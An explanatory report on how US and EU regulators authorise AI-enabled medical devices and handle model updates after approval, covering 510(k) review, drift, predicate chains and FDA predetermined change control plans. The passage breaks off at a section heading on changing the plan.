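# How Regulators Handle AI Medical and Surgical Devices That Change After Approval

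## How medical devices are authorised and why AI models in them change

An AI-enabled medical device is a medical device, or software that legally counts as one, whose function depends on an AI model. Most are programs that analyse medical images, but some are machines. Examples in Agler's *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026) include GI Genius, which helps doctors spot possible signs of colon cancer, and Maestro, a surgical system that moves its camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in view. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where Agler works, decides whether such products can be sold. In the European Union, private certifiers do most of this work under a common regulation.

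Once the device is on sale, its maker can retrain the model on new cases or replace it. Device regulation was not developed for products that change in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged in use, but they expect an AI-enabled device to change over its life.

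### What makes software a medical device

Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. US law covers instruments, machines and similar articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, unless they work mainly by chemical action, as drugs do. Software can meet that definition as part of hardware, such as a ventilator, or by itself, as a program on an ordinary hospital computer.

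In 2016 Congress excluded from the definition of a device software for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records and for storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians. Agler lists four conditions that such software must all meet to escape FDA oversight: it must not process medical images or signals from the body, it must display or analyse medical information, it must address its recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional independently check the basis for them. A program that suggests treatments to a clinician from a patient's written notes and shows its reasons can therefore escape oversight, but if its maker adds a feature that reads the patient's CT scan, that feature is a device.

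### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Devices in every class are subject to general controls, such as registration, quality management and the reporting of harm. Class II devices usually also have to meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Many class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. Nearly all the others reach the market by one of three routes.

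The most common route, 510(k), is named after a section of the statute. The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use (the medical purpose), technology and performance. The maker often doesn't need to run a new clinical trial.

If a device of low or moderate risk has no comparable device on the market to serve as its predicate, its maker can request De Novo classification. The FDA places the new type of device in class I or II and writes special controls for it where needed. Later devices can use the new device as their predicate.

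Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical evidence, not just that it is similar to an older product. Strictly speaking, only this route ends in an "approval". The FDA "clears" a 510(k) submission and "grants" a De Novo request, and "authorisation" covers all three.

### Risk classes and notified bodies in Europe

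The EU has no central agency that does the FDA's job for devices. Under the EU device regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, manufacturers use a set of rules to classify their own products, from class I through IIa and IIb to III. Under the rule for software, a program whose output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so little diagnostic AI falls in class I. The program is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

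The class determines who checks the maker's work. For most class I devices, the maker declares conformity itself. For devices in higher classes, it must apply to a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess and certify devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU. The maker has to show that the device meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements for its "intended purpose", the European term for intended use. It does not have to show that the device resembles a predicate.

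### Training, tuning and test data

US and European regulators judge an AI model largely by how it performs on a set of cases, so the choice of cases matters. The FDA distinguishes three kinds of data in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). An algorithm uses training data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The maker uses tuning data to compare a small number of trained models and choose among designs and settings. The maker uses test data only to estimate how well the finished model performs, and keeps them out of training.

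The FDA wants test data to represent the device's intended patients, to be independent of the training and tuning data, and generally to come from several sites that supplied neither. Separate sites are needed because a model can learn peculiarities of one hospital's scanners or record-keeping, and new cases from the same hospital would not expose the mistake.

AI developers commonly call the tuning set the "validation set". The FDA avoids this usage because "validation" already has a different meaning in device regulation. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, explained in its report on a later FDA draft that the agency uses the word for confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements of its intended use. A developer picks the model that did best on the tuning data, so its score on that data is likely to overstate its performance, and a reader who sees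 the score labelled "validation accuracy" could mistake it for proof that the device works.

### How a model changes after authorisation

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. To retrain it, engineers gather new cases, train and test a second version, and release that version, which is also locked. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all FDA scientists, call a model that moves through such versions "adaptive". They list the usual triggers for an update as a known change in the inputs, an observed fall in performance, a large stock of new training data, or a technical advance.

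Software updates a continuously learning model automatically while the model is in use, perhaps after every case. The FDA calls an update manual if it needs a person's input, action, review or decision, and automatic if software carries it out alone. By that definition, a model that retrains itself every night is not continuously learning if an engineer must release each update. Some writers use "adaptive" for models updated either way.

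Updates can also be global or local. A global update changes every copy of the device, so all users have the same model. A local update fits the model to one hospital or even one patient, as when a maker retrains a scan-reading model on images from a single hospital's machines. Both kinds can be manual or automatic. Local updates make testing harder because, after a year or two, one product name may cover dozens of models that behave differently, and testing one gives little information about the rest.

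Very few marketed devices seem to learn continuously, but the exact number is unknown. The FDA does not publish a count, and its public list of AI-enabled devices does not show how each model is updated. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, marketed models are generally locked after authorisation. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that the Chinese and Japanese regulators also tend to approve locked versions.

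According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices held 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, the latest of them authorised on 29 June. The list had 1,451 entries at the end of 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, reports that 1,553 of the 1,614 devices came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154. Annual authorisations rose from 6 in 2015 to 335 in 2025. As of September 2026, none of the listed devices used generative AI.

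The FDA warns on its list page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive. Staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so they can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. Each entry represents one submission, so a product cleared again after a change can appear twice.

### Drift, and the case for and against updating

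A locked model can get worse because of drift, which is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that affects how well an unchanged model performs. For example, a hospital may buy new scanners, or family doctors may begin referring people at an earlier stage of disease, so that the cases reaching the model no longer resemble those it learned from.

A model's accuracy can fall even when its software stays the same, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and is right for 95% of patients with clear lungs but only 75% of patients with lung scarring from earlier illness. In its first year at a hospital, it reads X-rays from 900 patients with clear lungs and 100 with scarring. It gets 855 and 75 of them right, an accuracy of 93%. The hospital then takes over a clinic for chronic lung disease, and the next thousand patients include 500 from each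 group. The model gets 475 and 375 right, so its accuracy falls to 85%. It is as accurate as before within each group, but more of its patients now have scarring.

Retraining the model on the clinic's patients can improve accuracy at this hospital but reduce it at others. Suppose the new version is right for 90% of patients with scarring, up from 75%, but for only 88% of those with clear lungs, down from 95%. At this hospital, it gets 890 of a thousand patients right, a gain of four percentage points. If the maker ships it as a global update, it also goes to hospitals that still see the old mix of 900 patients with clear lungs and 100 with scarring, where accuracy drops from 93% to about 88%. An average over all sites could hide that drop.

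Machine-learning researchers call this the trade-off between plasticity, a model's ability to learn new things, and stability, its ability to retain what it has already learned. Burgon and colleagues explored it with an X-ray classifier that they updated four times while the mix of patients and X-ray equipment shifted. They tested each version on 300 patients and ran the whole sequence 25 times. When the mix changed gradually and the model could learn freely, its performance held roughly steady on both current patients and those from earlier stages. When they repeated the experiment with all but the model's final layer frozen, it still did about as well as before on the earlier patients, but its performance on current patients fell slightly with each update.

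In their third experiment, Burgon and colleagues moved through three patient populations in quick succession, and the results were less steady. The model scored best when the test cases had become easier, and they attributed this more to the easier cases than to any improvement in the model. Scores can therefore mislead a maker who refreshes the test data along with the model, which there is good reason to do when patients are changing. They illustrate this with two models whose scores both rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. The old version of one would also have scored 0.8 on the new test cases, so retraining achieved nothing, while the other would have stayed at 0.6 without the update, so its whole gain is real. The maker can tell which has happened only by running the old version on the new cases.

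All of these shifts were simulated, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients at every stage, so the experiments cannot show how fast model performance declines in real hospitals. But they suggest that neither leaving a model unchanged nor retraining it is clearly safe, because an unchanged model may perform worse as the data drift and a retrained one may lose performance that a regulator has already checked.

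The rules can influence that choice. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, a study of gaps in European standards, finds no explicit provision in the EU device regulation for models that keep learning after sale, and warns that makers may respond by freezing them. The United States has partly addressed this problem. Since December 2022, its device law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise a list of future updates in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. For an update outside such a plan, the maker must first determine whether the change is large enough to need a new submission.

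## Which updates need a new review in the United States

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), determines which updates outside a change control plan need a new review. It applies to devices cleared through 510(k), and generally to those authorized through De Novo. The maker must file a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use. The maker can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

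A device maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. For example, a retrained model that finds many more tumours is significantly more effective, so it needs a new clearance even though patients would benefit.

The few AI-enabled devices with premarket approval (PMA) fall under a broader rule, 21 CFR 814.39(a). The maker must file a supplement, and generally wait for the FDA to approve it, before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes several kinds of supplement. For a minor software change, the maker and the agency can review the supplement together in a meeting. A significant software change goes into a 180-day supplement, usually with new laboratory tests but no new clinical trial. If the FDA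 needs substantial clinical data to judge a significant change in design or performance, it does a full review like the original one. If a change does not affect safety or effectiveness, the maker can include it in its annual report, or record it only in its own files if it is trivial.

### The questions a maker asks

The 510(k) regulation does not define "significantly". The FDA published its interpretation in 1997 and tried to revise it in 2011. Companies objected that the revision would multiply submissions, and in 2012 Congress made the FDA withdraw it, as the law firm Sidley (2017) recounts. The FDA's current advice on software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), is not binding.

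The maker works through this advice itself, starting with its own purpose. If it is changing the software in order to significantly improve clinical results, reduce a known risk or respond to reports of harm, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise it answers four questions in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker probably does not need a new 510(k).
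2. Does the change only return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Many bug fixes do, and they probably don't need a new 510(k) either. If the specification itself was wrong, the maker goes on to the next question.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
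4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications that are directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).

If the answers indicate that no submission is needed, the maker "documents to file," which means it keeps a written record of the change and its reasoning but sends nothing to the FDA.

Two of the FDA's worked examples show how a small difference can change the answer to the third question. Both involve a surgical robot that has two sets of position sensors and stops moving if they disagree by more than a set amount. False alarms keep interrupting surgeons. In one example, the maker allows the instrument tip to travel further before the robot stops. This loosens a safeguard against serious harm, so the maker needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the wider limit safe. In the other, the maker improves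 the calculation of movement and keeps the old limit. The third question doesn't require a new 510(k) for that change, so the maker goes on to the fourth.

Risk normally combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. But software failures are systematic, and the FDA advises makers to judge risk by severity alone when they can't estimate the probability of harm. This matters for diagnostic software because the agency considers misdiagnosis a possible cause of serious harm.

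If routine testing gives an unexpected result, the maker should reconsider a decision not to submit the change for review. Even so, a good result does not remove the duty to submit if the change could have had a significant effect.

### Three updates to one X-ray model

Suppose a maker sells a 510(k) device that flags chest X-rays showing a possible pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The maker fixes a security hole in the login page. The fix affects nothing else, so the maker records it in its own files instead of submitting a new 510(k). If the patch also replaced the code that prepares images for the model, the maker would have to go through the remaining questions.

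Next, the maker retrains the model on new X-rays but keeps the same intended use. None of the FDA's worked examples involves retraining. The closest is an intensive-care monitor whose maker enhances the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms. The change affects sensitivity (the share of true cases the device catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly identifies as healthy), so the maker needs a new 510(k). By analogy, a retrained X-ray model needs one if retraining could significantly change either figure, but the guidance gives no numerical threshold for a significant change.

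Retraining a model can improve its performance at one hospital and worsen it at another. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained pneumothorax models on X-rays from three US hospitals, then retrained each on 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. On average, retraining raised AUC by 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered it by 0.176 at the original one. One model rose from 0.645 to 0.883 at the new hospital and fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at the original. The team retrained only on the new hospital's images, and mixing in old ones might reduce the drop. Still, a maker would find it hard to argue before testing that such an update could not have a significant effect.

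Finally, the maker adds detection of lung nodules. This changes the device's medical purpose, and makers assess such changes under a companion document, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). A new disease target would almost certainly require a new submission, with data on how the new use might affect safety and effectiveness.

### Quality-system duties

Whether or not it files a submission, the maker has to put the update through its quality system, the procedures it uses to design, test and document its products. The FDA relies heavily on this, arguing that for many software changes, compliance with the quality rules can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness without a new 510(k).

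On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its own quality rules with an international standard, ISO 13485. The new *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) applies the standard's design requirements to all class II and III devices, and to class I devices automated with software. A device whose maker breaks the rule is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against both the device and those responsible.

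According to Tartal's FDA training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, the standard requires the maker to determine how significant a change is for the device's function, performance, usability, safety and intended use. Before releasing the change, the maker must review it, verify or validate it as appropriate, and approve it. Verification checks that the product meets its specification, so for the X-ray model it might confirm that the new version reaches the specified sensitivity. Validation checks that the product serves its intended use, and might confirm that the new version helps hospital staff find collapsed lungs sooner. The maker keeps the records in a design and development file.

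Device makers must control changes much as they did under the old rules, but FDA inspectors can now see more of how they do so. Internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews are no longer exempt from routine inspection, according to Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs*. Change control is one of six areas that the FDA's new inspection programme covers, as the software vendor Greenlight Guru notes in *FDA inspections under QMSR*.

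### Updates that makers assess themselves

A maker has a financial reason to decide that an update needs no submission. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the median 510(k) review of an AI-enabled device took 151 days in 2024. If the maker judges wrongly, the FDA may not find out until it inspects the company. The law firm AGG (2022) describes a company that changed a device without getting a new 510(k) or validating the changes. The FDA seems to have learned of this through an inspection.

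Public records therefore give only a partial count of updates. Wu and colleagues grouped 567 FDA authorisations, the latest from July 2023, into 416 distinct AI-enabled devices. They counted a new authorisation as an update if its predicate was an earlier AI-enabled device of the same type from the same maker. By this measure, makers had updated 101 devices at least once, a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation. Makers had added a new prediction task to 55 devices but reported retraining on new data for only six.

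The researchers suggest that makers have a stronger economic incentive to add features they can advertise than to improve existing models. That may be true, but the study could not detect retraining that makers had documented only in their own files. For another 22 devices, makers reported changing the model but didn't say how. The count of six devices is therefore a minimum, and the real number could be much higher.

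Small changes can also add up. The FDA therefore tells makers to compare each new version with the last one it cleared, not with the previous release. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cleared X-ray model catches 92% of collapsed lungs and each of four updates lowers that rate by one percentage point. Each version is almost as good as the one before, but the fourth is four points worse than the version the FDA reviewed. Comparing those two versions shows the total loss if the maker's tests are large enough to detect it. The maker still has to decide whether four points is significant. Once the FDA clears a newer version, that version becomes the baseline for later updates.

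### Chains of predicates

A device's predicate often reached the market by comparison with an older device, which may have had its own predicate. Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicates of 155 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared in 2024. Of the 141 different predicates, 137 had come through 510(k), and 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The median time since a predicate had reached the market was only 2.2 years, so a chain of predicates can gain several devices in a decade.

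In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicate chains of 98 AI products that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritise findings back to their origin. They found no mismatch in function among the 67 products that only prioritise urgent scans or the six that only detect abnormalities. The other 25, which help with diagnosis, all descended from QuantX, for breast lesions, or OsteoDetect, for bone fractures. The maker of Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, used OsteoDetect as its predicate, and Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast-cancer products. Another chain runs from QuantX through a breast ultrasound program to EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease.

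This does not show that any of these products works badly. Youssef and colleagues accept that the clearances may meet the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence, under which two programs can be comparable even if they look for different diseases. But an older program's good record in finding fractures does not show that a newer one can find breast cancer, so the evidence for the newer program's safety has to come from its own tests.

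An abstract in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), reports a similar pattern for clearances from 2019 to 2021, with tasks changing frequently along the chains, especially in radiology. The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. This is mildly reassuring, but a recall requires someone to notice the fault, and a hospital may never trace a missed diagnosis to the software.

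According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 4.3% of 510(k) devices had a predicate that was under recall at the time. Devices whose predicates had been recalled were also more likely to be recalled later, perhaps partly because some types of device are riskier than others. This research covers medical devices in general, and the link may not hold for AI.

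### The case for the 510(k) route

A predicate is useful to the FDA even when it is an imperfect match. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, it establishes the new device's class, the special controls that apply and the safety information used in the comparison. The maker must also support the new device's stated use with data. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that clearance is one of several controls, since most makers must also monitor harm, report corrections and recall faulty products.

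The 510(k) route is also faster. Almarie and colleagues found that De Novo requests took a median of 372 days to review, more than twice as long as 510(k) submissions. De Novo devices are new types and probably harder to assess, so choosing 510(k) saves a maker less time than this gap suggests. But if every retrained model needed a year-long review, hospitals could be left using an older, less accurate version in the meantime.

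How well these arguments answer the worry about predicates depends on the quality of the maker's data. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that makers of general-use devices usually don't supply results for specific clinical tasks. For example, a program cleared to sharpen scans may come with no data on whether it helps doctors find more small tumours. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* found that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. Outsiders often can't check even basic accuracy. Almarie and colleagues found that the public summaries of only 49 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity.

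## The US change control plan: authorising updates in advance

A maker that retrains its model every year could need a new 510(k) every year, and each review is likely to take months. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which lists the updates it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and what result each must reach. The maker submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later release a listed update without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the update passes its tests.

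When the FDA reviews a change control plan, it assesses how the maker proposes to test a model that does not exist yet, whereas an ordinary 510(k) gives it test results for a finished model. The maker later runs the test and judges for itself whether the new model has passed. The FDA expects the maker to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its quality-system records. Inspectors can examine those records, but probably only after hospitals have begun using the update.

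### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed these plans in April 2019 in a discussion paper on changes to AI-based medical software. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the FDA's notice of the final guidance.

Under section 515C, a maker does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. According to the Congressional Research Service, a device with premarket approval must also remain safe and effective after the change. The FDA can require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify people if the changed device does not work as intended.

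Congress did not limit section 515C to AI. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, officials called the section "self-executing" and said makers could already propose plans for any kind of device. The section covers only 510(k) and premarket approval, so for De Novo requests the FDA relies on its general power to classify new devices. The special controls it writes for such a device may include requirements for the plan.

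The FDA published draft guidance on change control plans for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found few differences between the two, apart from a wider scope that covers all AI, not just machine learning. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. The FDA's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* lists the reissue as "Level 2" guidance, a category for existing practices and minor changes in policy. The reissued document, as described in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), has the same three-part plan, flowchart and six worked examples as the 2024 version, so the reissue probably made little practical difference. An international group of regulators has since published its own principles for software change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators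 to adopt PCCPs*.

Section 515C is binding law but the FDA's guidance is not, so a maker can organise its plan differently from the FDA's recommendations if the plan still satisfies the statute and regulations. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the maker has to follow it, because the exemption covers only changes consistent with that plan.

### How a maker obtains a plan

Plans are optional. A maker can instead file a submission for each significant change, even one already listed in its plan. Changes too small to need a submission don't belong in a plan, since the maker can already carry them out under its quality system.

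A maker that wants to add a plan to a device it already sells must file a new submission covering both. It can't use a "special" 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a maker's own device. Baumhardt calls this exclusion unfortunate. In the FDA webinar, an official, Jessica Paulsen, responded to a similar complaint by saying that reviewers need a lot of information to assess a new plan, which may be difficult to handle through a special 510(k).

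During the review, the maker may have to revise the plan several times. If problems remain, the FDA can authorise the device on condition that the maker withdraws the plan. The FDA must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the maker's manufacturing breaks the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can withhold clearance if the violations are substantially likely to create a serious health risk.

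### The description of modifications

The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. One is the description of modifications, in which the maker lists each update, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The FDA advises makers to include only a limited number of specific updates that they can verify and validate.

The maker of the X-ray device that flags possible collapsed lungs could, to use invented figures, propose to "raise sensitivity from 88% to at least 92% by retraining on new X-rays from the same types of machine". The FDA can assess that, whereas "improve the model" would be too vague to test. The maker also states how often it expects to release updates, whether a person or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

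### The modification protocol

The plan's modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each update. It has four components.

The first is data management. The maker describes which patients' data it will collect, from how many hospitals, and how it will establish the right answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. For the X-ray device, three radiologists might read each image separately, with a rule for settling disagreements. The maker also explains how it will keep the test data sequestered, meaning out of reach of the people and software that develop the model. This is harder if the maker uses the same test cases for several updates, because developers can learn from each round of results which changes raise the score. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

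For retraining, the maker identifies which parts of the model can change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new cases, a fixed date or evidence of drift. It has to justify each planned change to the model's architecture, such as a change in the number of layers in a neural network. It also explains how it will limit overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training cases that do not hold for other patients.

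For performance evaluation, the maker sets out the study design, performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria are results, fixed in advance, that an update must reach before release. The maker must check the qualities it did not intend to change as well as the one it wanted to improve. If the software controls hardware, the maker must also test the effect on the hardware.

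The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the original X-ray model caught 88% of collapsed lungs, the latest one catches 94% and a newly retrained one catches 90%. The retrained model is better than the original, but hospitals that switched to it from the latest version would miss more cases. If makers compared each new version only with the latest one, they could overlook small losses that add up over several updates.

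In the protocol, the maker must also commit to recording any test failure it can't resolve and to withholding the update. It can repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is sensible if a damaged file spoiled the results, for example. But the maker does the investigating, so a company under pressure to release could be too quick to blame something other than the model.

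The last component, update procedures, covers how the maker will install the new version, protect it against cyberattack and inform users. It also covers how the maker will monitor the device afterwards and, where applicable, when it will restore the previous version.

### Linking each update to its test

One protocol may cover several updates, so the FDA recommends a traceability table to show reviewers which methods apply to each update. The table has a row for each update and a column for each component of the protocol. The example below uses the layout and method letters of the FDA's sample, with invented entries for the X-ray device.

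| Planned update | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find more collapsed lungs | Method A: new X-rays from ten hospitals, with three other hospitals supplying the test cases | Method D: retrain the whole model after collecting 20,000 new X-rays | Method G: sensitivity of at least 92%, with specificity no more than one point below the original | Method J: install overnight, revise the instructions, notify users and monitor errors |
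| Accept images from more types of X-ray machine | Method A | Method E: change only the software that prepares images for the model | Method H: performance on each new machine equivalent to performance on the original machines | Method J |
| Work better for patients with lung scarring | Method B: additional X-rays from chest clinics | Method F: retrain with a larger share of scarring cases | Method I: sensitivity at least five points higher in these patients, with no more than a one-point loss in others | Method J |

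A gap in such a table would show that the maker had not explained how it would test a promised update. The FDA would still have to judge whether each method was good enough.

### The impact assessment

In the third part of the plan, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the updates, including the risk that the model becomes biased against some patients. For each update, the maker compares the original device with a version that has only that update. It then explains how its planned tests will control the risks, how each update affects the others, and what the combined effect of all the updates will be.

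Updates can interact even if each works well alone. The retrained X-ray model may do well on images from the original machines, and the original model may do well on images from the new machines. Neither result shows that the retrained model can read images from the new machines. Three separate updates allow eight versions of the device: the original, three with one update, three with two, and one with all three. Ten updates allow 1,024. This may be one reason the FDA advises keeping the list short.

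### What a plan can and cannot cover

The FDA names three kinds of update that may be suitable:

- Better measured performance, usually from retraining on new data of the same kind from the same patient population.
- New sources of input, such as another brand of scanner, and in limited cases a new type of input, such as the patient's age.
- Use in a specific subgroup of the authorised population for which the maker previously had too little data.

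Each update should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and none can change the intended use. The FDA also generally wants the indications for use, which describe the device's target condition and patients, to stay the same. The agency thinks most changes to the indications would be hard to judge in advance, but it may accept some, such as naming another device that works with the product.

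The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices. In each example, the maker already has an authorised plan.

| Device | Update that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for a clinician | Adding two smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specification in the plan | Using heat-sensing cameras, or offering the software directly to patients |
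| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining to improve recommendations for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | Making the same update with a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Ultrasound software that highlights possible shoulder abnormalities | Retraining that significantly improves both sensitivity and specificity | Claiming better performance in a subset of child patients, which the plan did not mention |
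| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Raising sensitivity and adding compatible X-ray machines | Adding detection of collapsed lungs |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancer with the help of a drug | Processing images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy | Using data from patients outside the intended population, or changing the dose of the drug |

An update can be of a kind that plans can include and still fall outside a particular device's plan. In the ultrasound example, the device was already authorised for children, and a plan can include better performance in a subgroup. But the maker had not listed that improvement, so the FDA had never reviewed a test for it. In the feeding-tube example, the new function had the same sensitivity and specificity as the existing one, but detecting collapsed lungs is a different task and was not in the plan.

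The FDA also weighs risk, so it may accept an update for one device and reject a similar update for a more dangerous one. It considers some changes unsuitable for any plan. In the FDA webinar, Aneesh Deoras, an assistant director at the agency, expected that most studies on patients under a plan would not need the special permission that the FDA requires for riskier device trials. Deoras thought a change serious enough to need that permission would probably be too significant for a plan. Another official, Nicholas Petrick, saw difficulties in using a plan to add AI to a device that had none, because the maker's original studies might not suit the new software.

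### Automatic and site-specific updates

A maker can propose a plan for a continuously learning model, but the FDA says only that it "will consider" such plans. It regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far the model can change by itself. It also advises makers to discuss a plan with reviewers before submitting it.

The testing requirements still apply. If the model updates overnight and no engineer checks the result, software presumably has to run the acceptance test, recognise a failure and block the release. The test also needs fresh cases with reliable answers, which may be the hardest part if the answers depend on radiologists. The FDA doesn't explain how a maker could meet these requirements, and in all six of its worked examples the maker carries out the updates itself. It also gives no specific advice on generative AI. Officials in the webinar said the guidance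 applies to such devices but recommended talking to the agency early.

For a local update, the maker has to identify the local conditions that justify a different version. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model on patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the relevant sites. It checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and harmful events, using limits fixed in the protocol. The labelling has to describe the version each user has, including any changes specific to the site, so the maker has to keep a separate description up to date for each local version.

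### One update, from retraining to release

Before releasing an update, a maker with a plan checks whether the description of modifications covers the update and, if it does, whether the maker has followed the methods in the modification protocol and met the acceptance criteria. If so, the maker records the update and its analysis in its quality system and can release the update without a new submission. Otherwise, the maker follows the ordinary rules for device changes.

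The FDA illustrates this with intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The authorised plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity must not fall below the original's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

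The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original device detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. The maker retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. False alarms fall from 30 to 20 per hundred patient-days, and measured sensitivity falls to 89.5%. The update passes if the test is large enough to show with statistical confidence that true sensitivity is above 88%. The maker then revises the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the new version.

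The FDA describes the aim as "maintaining or increasing sensitivity", but a non-inferiority margin allows a small loss. If the loss were two points, the device would miss 20 more patients in every thousand who became unstable. That could be worth accepting if staff respond faster when there are fewer false alarms, but the test in the example measures only the alarms. When it reviews the plan, the FDA has to decide whether the margin is acceptable. The maker measures the loss against the original device each time, so a later update can't add another two-point loss. The updated device's sensitivity would also have to stay above 88%.

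In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds no change in sensitivity or false alarms, but the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this. Doing so requires a new submission, because the description of modifications did not include prediction and the protocol had no method for testing it. A prediction may also lead staff to treat a patient who is still stable, so a false one could cause a different kind of harm.

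### When a maker departs from its plan

The FDA treats a maker's failure or inability to follow its authorised plan as a deviation. In the ventilator example, the maker retrained the model for the patients named in the plan but had to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The plan listed the update, but the maker needed a new submission because the FDA had not agreed to that way of establishing the right answers.

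If a change is not listed in the plan, the maker assesses it under the ordinary rules and may find that it is too small to need a submission. A submission is much more likely to be needed if the maker carries out a listed update without following the plan, because a plan contains only changes that would generally need a submission without it. The FDA encourages makers to contact the agency if they think a deviation is not significant.

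If a maker sells a device after deviating from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded", even if it has harmed no one. Federal law prohibits the sale of adulterated or misbranded devices across state lines, and the FDA can seize them or seek an injunction. Skipping an update listed in the plan does not count as deviating from it.

### Changing the plan itself

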